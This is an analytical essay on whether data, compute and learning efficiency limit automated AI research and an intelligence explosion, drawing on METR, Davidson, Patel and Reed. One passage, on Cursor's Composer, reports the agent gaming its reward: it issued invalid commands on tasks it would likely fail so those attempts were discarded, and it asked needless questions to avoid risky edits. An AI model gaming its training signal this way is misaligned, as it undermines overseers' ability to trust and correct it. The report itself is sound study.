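OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In March 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that AI could do a week's worth of his experiments in a weekend, but that he would not yet let it design a whole system.

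The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

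METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a batch of new data might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. A steady supply of new training environments might explain it, and AI may be helping to build them. So the 80% could include gains that AI produced by improving the data.

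According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that a lack of algorithms, computing or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence on the data question from inside a leading company, but it is hard to rely on because METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, where a data shortage is least likely to show.

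Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a guess METR treats as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. On LessWrong, Thomas Kwa and a commenter discuss the case in which half of a team's work is not coding and faster coding cannot replace it. Instantaneous coding would then at most double the team's output. Kwa, who works at METR, notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

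The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, bases its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* mainly on METR's estimate. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the update's forecasters all expect that AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters put the present acceleration about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

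The group based its earlier estimates of AI's effect on other evidence. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast. According to the AI Futures Project, he considered a METR trial that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4 times, and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 times for research labour as a whole. The new forecast has a better basis because it starts from measured progress at a company, but it has the weaknesses of METR's index. Mowshowitz notes that much of the discussion treats research taste as the main remaining limit, and the index hardly measures it.

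### Methods that nobody has written about

Models learned much of their skill at AI research from human writing. They learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs, and the original paper was a tiny part of that material. When AI invents a technique of similar importance, no such material about it will exist. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability the paradigm tax. A model might match human researchers at today's methods, use them to invent better ones, and then fall below human level because it understands the new methods less well. New programming languages and new ways of organising research could have the same effect, and existing RL environments would train models in outdated practice.

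Davidson thinks that adding the model's write-up of its invention to the next training set would help less than one might expect, because current models need many varied examples to understand something well. The lab would therefore have to produce many different texts about the invention.

A lab could generate training documents about a new method with little compute. A million documents of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, or about 0.003% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Finding out what to write would take more compute. The human literature on the Transformer records what happened when thousands of people tried it on different problems. Without similar experiments on the new method, a model's account of the results would be guesswork, so the lab would have to run those experiments. It would also have no human text about the method to mix with the synthetic text,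 although such mixtures often work better than synthetic text alone.

Another remedy is a way of training models that needs fewer examples. The tax disappears once models learn from as little data as people do, but Davidson does not expect that until late in a software intelligence explosion. Models could also study a new method's code and documentation while they work, but this would use compute each time, and models can't yet learn this way over long projects as flexibly as people can. A company could avoid the tax by using only familiar methods, but it would then give up some of its best ideas.

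Companies' private software is a partial test, because the public has written little about it. OpenAI reports that its agents are very good at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Teams that held office hours for such problems have had fewer visitors in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. This suggests models can learn an unfamiliar system from the code and documents at hand. The agents have had low success at writing software to run models, which might be because there are few public examples, but OpenAI does not give a reason. Private software is mostly made from familiar parts, so a new kind of learning system would be a harder test.

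This disadvantage might eventually become an advantage. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that people also learn new methods slowly, and nobody has years of experience with a technique that has just been invented. Thousands of copies of an AI could read everything about the technique and practise it at the same time.

### Would the penalties build up?

Davidson argues that handicaps like the paradigm tax would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping its acceleration, because every new method arrives without a literature, which slows every step about equally. The argument depends on the slowdown being about equal at each step. Suppose that, with no handicap, three successive steps of progress would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each a third shorter than the last.

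| Penalty | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 |
| 50% at every step | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Compounding by 20% a step | 14.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Compounding by 50% a step | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A constant penalty leaves the acceleration intact. If the penalty compounds by 50% per step, successive steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long as they otherwise would, and the acceleration disappears. Davidson's conclusion can still hold with some compounding, as the row for 20% shows, but how much depends on how strong the acceleration was to begin with. If each step were only a tenth shorter than the last, a penalty that compounded by about 11% would cancel the acceleration.

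The evidence suggests that the paradigm tax is a roughly constant penalty, because each part of the human literature can go out of date only once. If half of the still useful literature became obsolete at each step, models would have lost 50% of it after one step, 75% after two and 88% after three, so the penalty would grow at first and then level off. Better learning methods would meanwhile reduce it.

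Research taste is a more likely source of compounding. A reader of Davidson's article suggests that acceleration may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because researchers at a moving frontier have to keep acquiring new taste from few examples. The faster the field changed, the less time models would have to acquire it. Davidson expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. He thinks AI without people would have to rely on constant testing and a lot of extra thinking, which he accepts would slow research considerably. The closed-off lab with no human researchers would face the full slowdown.

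OpenAI's figures are weak evidence that such handicaps are not yet compounding. From March to October, success rose by 22 percentage points on tasks of four to eight hours and by 23 points on tasks of two to four hours, although longer tasks provide fewer examples and later feedback, which could have made agents fall further behind on them. However, people chose the tasks and may have changed what they delegated, and all of this happened below the level of the best human researchers. Nobody has evidence from above that level, where data of better than human quality would also become harder to make.

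Smaller gains from each new idea could also slow research further by requiring more experiments. If the remaining ideas each bring half as much improvement as earlier ones, a lab needs about four times as many runs to tell a real gain from chance. Forecasts based on past trends already include some of this difficulty because human researchers have faced it too, though they did so while their supply of chips was growing fast.

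### A shortage of data or of computing

In AI research, a shortage of data is easy to confuse with a shortage of computing, because experiments use computing to produce data. We can distinguish them by asking whether more chips would solve the problem. More chips would let a lab find out whether an idea works at large scale, but not what goes wrong in a chip factory. By this test, what a lab lacks for automating its own research is mostly computing. The main exceptions, where it lacks data, are manufacturing and the unrecorded judgement of its own staff.

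*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can make up for scarce computing. It measured the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of computing to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Extra researchers can largely replace computing if the elasticity is above 1, but they add less and less if it is below 1, and at zero they add nothing unless computing grows too.

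They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. When they counted all research computing alike, the elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that a lab with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up by adding AI researchers. When they counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

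The difference arises because computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade studied, and labs bought far more of it per person, which looks like substitution of computing for people. But the largest models also grew, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, and labs did not replace people with more of these experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

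The first estimate is also less stable than the paper suggests. It falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of computing. The paper describes the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but the original estimate is above the threshold of 1 and 0.89 is below it. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 provides some further, mixed evidence. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the reinforcement learning experiments OpenAI analysed, the computing used for Astra fell by 59% in a week. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips.

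But when OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing. If labour were useless without more computing, and computing were the scarce input, nobody should accept that trade. The answer may not hold for periods longer than three months, but it suggests that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is well above zero for now.

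How much a lab can learn from its own experiments depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. A third of the computing used in a full training run is enough for about 333 experiments that each use a thousandth of it. If their results reliably hold at full size, a lab can learn a great deal from a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, the lab needs full-size experiments to get results it can trust, and the same computing covers only a third of one.

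## Whether better learning algorithms reduce the need for data

Data is a problem for AI companies largely because current models need far more examples than people do to learn most jobs. Davidson's forecast that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within about a year assumes that automated researchers will first build a machine that learns as efficiently as a person.

### How large the gap is

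In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Companies train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as many as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion uses a million times as many, so Patel's figure of "close to a million fold" is near the top of the range. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 165,000.

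Patel also compares how people and self-driving cars learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, but has also spent 16 years, or about 93,000 waking hours, learning how objects move and how people behave. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting those years. That looks too high for Waymo's real driving. Its cars have driven a few hundred million miles without a driver, which at 20 miles an hour is 10 to 15 million hours, or 100 to 200 times the teenager's waking hours.

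| What one counts | Person | Machine | Ratio | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million tokens | 33 trillion tokens | 165,000 | The senses, and the model's much wider knowledge |
| Language and all the senses | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | 33 trillion tokens | About 100 to 3,000 | The model's much wider knowledge |
| Driving practice | 20 hours | 10–15 million hours | Over 500,000 | Childhood |
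| Driving practice and childhood | 93,000 hours | 10–15 million hours | 100 to 200 | Driving in simulators |

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on what one counts. The language figures also compare learners with different knowledge, since no 18-year-old has read as much law and medicine as a frontier model. The BabyLM challenge, a research competition, comes closer to a fair comparison by giving models about as many words as a child hears. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) puts that at roughly 100 million words by the age of 12. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may train on the text up to ten times and use unlimited computing power. But the competition mostly tests grammar and other basic language skills, so its results don't show how much text a model would need to match a competent adult.

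Patel rejects the common objection that evolution did the human equivalent of pretraining. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes and frontier models take up terabytes, so he argues that evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained model in the genome. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and each brain then does the learning itself. If he is right, the method behind human learning is compact, which is encouraging for anyone hoping automated researchers will find something similar.

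Patel also doubts that the senses explain much, because people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. This is good evidence that people can become intelligent without sight or hearing, but weaker evidence that they could do so without any sensory experience, since a blind child still touches things and moves around.

Another explanation is that brains are bigger than today's models, and bigger models learn more from each example. Patel estimates how much this could help using DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, which gives a model's loss as *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. When a developer splits computing power optimally between the two, the parameter term is about 0.8 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data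 term could be 1.8 times as large for the same loss. With DeepMind's value of 0.28 for β, that allows about 8 times less text (1.8^(1/0.28) ≈ 8). Patel's figure is about 10. Size alone therefore cannot account for a 165,000-fold gap, at least with the training methods that the formula describes.

The amount of data a trained model needs to learn its next skill matters more for automating work. Patel says that each new skill takes hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and that a model attempts each exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

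He accepts that this hardly matters for common tasks, because a company trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. It matters for tasks that differ between workplaces. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell). An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory.

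### Whether learning algorithms transfer

In an article for Forethought, Davidson responds to the data objection by arguing that automated researchers could develop an efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, and that it would then learn real jobs from about as much data as a person needs. He does not expect a model trained in a data centre to know how to do most jobs, but he distinguishes the model from the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the procedure that trained it can train another network to play Go. He cites AlphaZero, the Transformer architecture and human beings as evidence.

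DeepMind used essentially the same AlphaZero procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a new network for each on millions of games of self-play. Learning chess did not reduce the number of games the program needed for Go. AlphaZero could play so many games only because the rules gave it a perfect simulator. The news site Transformer reports a counter-example from the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say self-driving cars followed a similar path of repeated practice but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical problems limited how quickly each round of learning could happen.

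Researchers developed the Transformer architecture for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control, but developers had to collect a large amount of new data for each. According to Patel, millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work, although a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. He concludes that robotics mainly lacks a good learning algorithm. This supports Davidson's view that a better algorithm would make a big difference, but it also shows that an architecture can work in a new field without learning efficiently there.

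Human learning is better evidence because it is both general and efficient. Davidson points out that it evolved for life on the savanna, not for reading or string theory. People still need a lot of teaching, though. A physicist studies for about 20 years, using textbooks and exercises that other people have refined for human learners. There is also a selection effect, since people invented all modern jobs, and work that nobody could learn would never have become a job. But an AI would have to learn these same jobs, so this does not weaken Davidson's case much.

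AlphaZero and the Transformer show that a learning method can work in a new field if it gets plenty of data from that field. Humans show that a general learner can learn from little data, but their example doesn't show that a lab could find such a learner within a year or two.

It is also unclear whether a gain in efficiency in one field would carry over to others. Suppose a new method halves the number of examples a model needs to learn programming by making better use of error messages. Nursing has no error messages, so the method might not help a model learn nursing. Davidson limits his claim to algorithms that don't look highly specialised to the field where researchers developed them. A lab would have to test whether an algorithm meets that condition.

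### Better training from scratch

Researchers have made progress on training from scratch, mostly with small datasets. The about 5-fold gain from Kim and colleagues and the about 13-fold gain from *q0* both came from experiments with at most 200 million tokens.

Kim and colleagues also tested something closer to learning a new job, by taking a model that already had general training and training it further on mathematical text. Going through 4 billion tokens several times and averaging several models gave better results than the usual method did with 73 billion tokens, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

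Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, studied how to keep improving a model trained on 100 million tokens as computing grows. Earlier recipes began to do worse beyond about 10^19 FLOP, partly because they used the same training settings for models of every size. Baron and colleagues worked out how the best settings change with model size, the amount of text and the number of passes over it. They also averaged several models. Their results kept improving up to 10^20 FLOP, where perplexity was 14% lower than the earlier recipe's best.

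Extra passes through the text bring diminishing returns. In the *q0* experiments, averaging eight ordinary models trained for a total of 256 passes was about 10 times as data-efficient as the reference model. The new method was about 12 times as data-efficient with the same number of passes, and 12.9 times with 960.

Still, a lab can use a lot of compute on a small dataset. Training on 100 million tokens 400 times takes about as much compute as training on 40 billion new tokens, or 0.1% of what DeepSeek used for a model of the same size. So these methods suit a lab with a small record of some job better than one that wants to repeat all of pretraining. Nobody has shown that they would bring models close to human efficiency, and Davidson himself is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people.

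### Learning while working

A model can also learn without further training, from the instructions, notes and results in its context window (the material it can take into account at one time). Davidson thinks this is already far more efficient than training. He expects that for this to work over months, models will have to keep their notes as internal "thoughts" instead of words, which may take a design change as large as the introduction of the Transformer.

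Epoch AI tests this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game. The part it uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 games, even though they could take notes. The models tried few of the possible strategies. A guide by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

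Three months later, models were learning from additional games. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in one version of the test Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two. Other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra's average score is now above the median person's.

This comparison is unusually fair because Epoch AI gave people the same rules and the same limit of ten games. It suggests that a model with general training may need about as much experience as a person to learn some new tasks. But a high score can come from skill the model already had, so Astra's score does not show that it learns as well as people do. The test also covers only one game, while a job involves months of experience. An outside audit found that the agents often left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes,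 which would be a bigger problem over months than over ten games.

### Imagining experience

A machine can learn to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions and then practise using those predictions, much as a person can think back over a mistake and consider what else might have worked. EfficientZero, which Davidson cites, learned Atari games this way from about two hours of play per game.

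Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, applied the idea to Minecraft, a much more complex game. It learned to predict the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised only inside its own predictions. It was the first system to find diamonds without playing the real game during training. An earlier system had used about 100 times as much data and done worse. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, far more than a person needs to learn Minecraft.

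The value of imagined practice depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the recordings never show what happens when a player digs into lava, the system has to guess, and it may practise the wrong response thousands of times. Transformer reports the same worry about real work, that models do not yet understand messy workplaces well enough to simulate them and need data from those workplaces to gain that understanding. Imagined practice can still be useful, because a lab could start with a little real data, build a rough simulation, and collect more data where the simulation's predictions turn out to be wrong.

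### Finding a new kind of learner

If none of these methods is enough, Davidson expects AI companies to use many automated researchers in parallel to search for entirely new ones. Nobody has done this yet, so there are no measured results.

Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers would discover a learning algorithm that needs less data. He says that people have looked for such an algorithm for most of a century, and that the automated researchers would lack the learning abilities children have. Reed told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be worst at coming up with new paradigms.

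But a researcher can lack an ability and still build a machine that has it, just as engineers who could not fly built aeroplanes. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, even though these systems learn less efficiently than children. A search for a better learning algorithm would also have a fairly clear score, because a lab can give each candidate a small dataset and measure what it learns. This score is less reliable than a proof checker, because a method that works in small experiments may fail in large models.

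Patel also argues that if AI companies expected a human-like learner soon, they would not pay so much to teach models Excel and web browsing one skill at a time. This spending is reasonable evidence of what companies expected in late 2025, but a company that expected to automate its research in 2028 would still want to sell useful products until then. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years.

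### When there is no data at all

Reed's objection that efficiency cannot help without data matters only if a lab would have none. An efficient AI could start a job with general knowledge and collect data from the first day, as a new employee does.

In Reed's drone example, a learner that needed thousands of crashes would be useless in a war, but one that needed ten might be very valuable. So the objection refutes the idea that an AI could know how to do every job before it is used outside the data centre, but not Davidson's claim that it could learn jobs quickly afterwards. Davidson himself says that AI would still need real-world data for real-world tasks.

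Some questions require a minimum amount of data, however good the learner, because outcomes vary by chance. If one treatment helps 50% of patients and another helps 60%, a standard trial needs nearly 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A better learner could run fewer trials by choosing more promising treatments, or take more measurements from each patient. But it could not tell from five patients which of two such similar treatments was better, and if the disease develops slowly, it would have to wait just as long for the results.

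### How a lab could choose a learning algorithm

Reed also doubts that a lab could choose a good learning algorithm without varied real problems. Davidson answers that the lab could test the algorithm on very different digital tasks. For example, it could develop the algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. If the algorithm did poorly, the lab would revise it and test it again. Davidson adds that evolution was not directed at producing a learner that would work in new settings, whereas AI companies would pursue that goal deliberately and could measure their progress.

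Because of Goodhart's law, the lab would need new tasks for every serious test. AI could build many of them, but digital tasks have a lot in common. A computer can restart them, they usually give feedback quickly, and no patient gets hurt when the learner makes a mistake. An algorithm could transfer across a hundred such tasks and still depend on features they all share.

Only real tasks can rule that out, but the lab might not need many. If an algorithm learned 30 out of 30 jobs picked at random, the lab could be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than about 10% of all jobs. With ten successes out of ten, that limit would be 26%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 successes with no failures. These figures assume that the lab picks the jobs at random and doesn't also use them to improve the algorithm. A large AI company could probably arrange 30 trials with its customers,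 so Reed's objection does not show that deployment throughout the economy has to come first. However, a completely sealed lab could not run any trials, and 30 would be too few for work where rare failures kill people.

### The thin record of efficiency gains

Reed also doubts that AI companies have made their models much more data-efficient so far. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress do not show whether he is right. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months, but this could happen without any reduction in the amount of text a model needs. Davidson agrees that it is unclear how much data efficiency has improved.

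Patel offers indirect evidence that data has mattered more than algorithms. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that rivals can copy data, but not training tricks, by collecting answers from a company's public model, so data must be the main source of progress. This evidence is not very strong, because algorithms spread in other ways. Six months earlier, Patel himself suggested that staff moving between companies, rumours and reverse engineering might explain why nobody keeps a lead for long.

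The record is thin partly because companies had little reason to learn more from each page while new text was cheap. Researchers who have tried since 2025 have quickly found gains of 5 to 17 times. But these gains came largely from old techniques, such as averaging several models, and 17 times is small next to a gap of 165,000 times. The improvement in learning while working is more promising, because it came within months and starts from models that already have general knowledge.

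If that kind of learning reached human level, an AI might learn a job from a few months of experience, as a new employee does, instead of from demonstrations by hundreds of experts. An AI company would still have to collect that experience for each kind of work.

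## How quickly data can be gathered from work, products and the physical world

How long it would take to collect that experience depends partly on how much of it the AI needs, whether people agree to share their work, and how soon anyone can tell whether the work was good.

### Feedback from people using a product

The fastest source of real-world data is a product that many people already use. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company turns these responses into training data. In a simplified version of its scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. A model trained to maximise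 this score therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it.

This kind of training needs fresh data, because the calculation is only valid for suggestions made by the current version of the model. After each adjustment, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people respond. In September 2025, each round of this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, so about 25 to 33 million came in during each round. The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came mostly from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

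Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts them into scores, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small for so much feedback, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

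Jackson and colleagues rely on real users because they find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. That supports Reed's view that some data comes only from deployment. But Goodhart's law applied here too. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, though Cursor noticed the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring.

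Few products have enough users for this. If 3,000 hospital staff each made 100 decisions a day with the help of an AI, they would need almost three months to produce as many responses as Cursor's users can in an hour and a half. But the data is very valuable to a company that does have enough users. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says user data enabled Cursor and its rival Windsurf to train competitive models without the resources of a large AI lab.

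### Paying experts and recording workers

OpenAI's Project Mercury hired former investment bankers to produce demonstrations. According to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025), applicants talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and then took tests on financial statements and modelling. Each contractor was expected to write one request in simple terms each week and build the matching financial model in Excel. A reviewer commented on the work, and the contractor fixed any problems before OpenAI used it. At that rate, 100 contractors would produce about 5,000 models a year.

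OpenAI could use the request and the finished spreadsheet as a demonstration. It could also give the request to a model as an RL task and score the result against the expert's version. Suppliers often don't know how AI companies use what they sell. The founder of one company that builds RL environments told Epoch AI that it would be hard to say how much customers used the environments for RL and how much they used them to produce demonstrations.

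When no program can check the answer, experts write a marking scheme, or rubric. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's medical benchmark. If a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, the model earns points for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and start CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. People in the industry say that a rubric often takes 10 hours or more to write, and that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands per training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about 500 person-years of work.

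Recording people at their ordinary work can be cheaper, because their employer already pays them for that work. The recording pairs what was on the screen with what the worker did next, so a model can learn to predict the action much as it learns to predict the next token. But the recording leaves out the worker's reasons and contains mistakes and interruptions. Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use as they are. Asking workers to explain their actions would help but would slow them down.

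An AI company could also buy a business's existing records, such as emails, support tickets, successive drafts and accounts. It could give a model the records up to some point in an old project, ask it what to do next, and compare its answer with what the staff did and how the project turned out. Old records are the only quick way to get feedback on slow work, because the outcomes are already known. But they cannot show what would have happened if the staff had chosen differently, and they leave out whatever people settled by talking.

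| Source | What the model can learn from | Time before it is useful | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product use | Accepted, rejected and corrected answers | Hours | Users and their employers |
| Paid experts | Demonstrations, tasks and rubrics | Days to weeks | The experts |
| Recordings of work | Screens or video, paired with actions | Months | Workers and their employers |
| Company records | Past decisions and their outcomes | As soon as the sale is complete | The company, and sometimes its customers |
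| Physical trials | Measured results | Hours to decades | Owners of sites, and often regulators |

### What AI companies spend

Nobody publishes a total for spending on data. In December 2025, *Feeding the machine* reported rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for that year, most of it from about five companies. Suppliers have grown quickly since then. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of the money came from makers of large general-purpose models. Sacra, a market research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train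 AI* reports that Handshake, a competitor, was approaching $1 billion a year.

Suppliers' revenue overstates how much expert work goes into the best models. Forethought points out that it includes the suppliers' margins, routine work by non-experts, and sales to other customers. But it leaves out what AI companies spend making data themselves. Epoch AI found that, at three companies, final training runs accounted for a minority of spending on research computing. Some of the rest goes to generating data.

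Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, draws much the same conclusion from this spending as Patel. If models were learning to generalise, he says in *Feeding the machine*, they should need less human data as they improved, but the companies are buying more than ever. However, higher spending alone doesn't show that models are failing to generalise. A company might also buy more data because each example has become more valuable, for instance if a better model can turn a few rubrics into a product that banks will pay for.

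### A thousand people for four months

Davidson argues that gathering the data for most jobs would be quick if everybody cooperated. In his example for Forethought, 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That gives about 333 person-years of data per job, which he rounds to 300.

Whether this is enough depends on how efficient the learner is. If a person needs two years of experience to become competent at the job, the recordings contain about 167 times that much. The table gives the results for more and less efficient learners.

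| Experience the AI needs, relative to a person | Total | Time with 1,000 people recording | People needed to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 person-years | Less than a day | 6 |
| 10 times | 20 person-years | About a week | 60 |
| 100 times | 200 person-years | 2.4 months | 600 |
| 1,000 times | 2,000 person-years | 2 years | 6,000 |
| 165,000 times | 330,000 person-years | 330 years | 990,000 |

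The last row uses the ratio of the text DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on to the words a person takes in by adulthood. A model that already had general training would presumably need far less data to learn one more job. Under Davidson's plan, an AI could therefore learn 100 times less efficiently than a person and still finish on time, provided that watching other people do the job is a good substitute for doing it.

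That condition is demanding. Recordings contain only other people's mistakes, so a model trained on them doesn't have its own mistakes corrected, as a trainee does. It may end up in situations that no competent worker would have got into, with no example of how to get out. Davidson's AI could get some corrections by trying the job under supervision, but that would add time.

Four months of recordings from 1,000 accountants add up to 333 person-years, but they do not follow anyone through a full year. If all the accountants record from March to June, nobody records the year-end accounts. A three-year construction project would appear only in four-month pieces. The recordings could cover every stage of such projects, but the AI could not connect an early decision to a late failure unless somebody also supplied the records of how each project ended.

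Money would probably not be the main obstacle. A thousand people doing the same job for four months would work about 670,000 hours. At $100 an hour, the wage AI 2027 assumes for people who record long tasks, that would cost $67 million per job, or $67 billion for 1,000 different jobs. If people instead wore cameras at their ordinary jobs for an extra $10 an hour, covering 1,000 jobs would cost $6.7 billion, which is less than AI companies reportedly spent on data in 2025.

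Reed's objection is mostly that it would take many attempts. He told Transformer to imagine that every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. He suspects that the AI would first need months of this data, that the first round would fail, and that people would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add up to several years. TSMC has well over 70,000 employees, so four months of recordings would come to more than 23,000 person-years, about 70 times Davidson's figure. Reed evidently doesn't think more hours of video would solve the problem.

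The delay from a failed round depends on why it failed. If the training method was wrong, researchers can try another on the same recordings, and automated researchers might do this very quickly. If the recordings lacked something important, such as the temperature inside a machine or the reason for an adjustment, people have to record again. Suppose a round takes four months to collect and two months to try out. Two rounds would fit within Davidson's forecast of about a year, and a third would bring the total to 18 months. The process would take Reed's several years only if most rounds failed for lack of the right measurements, or if the work itself was slow to give results. That may well be true of chip manufacturing, but it probably isn't true of bookkeeping.

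### Getting permission

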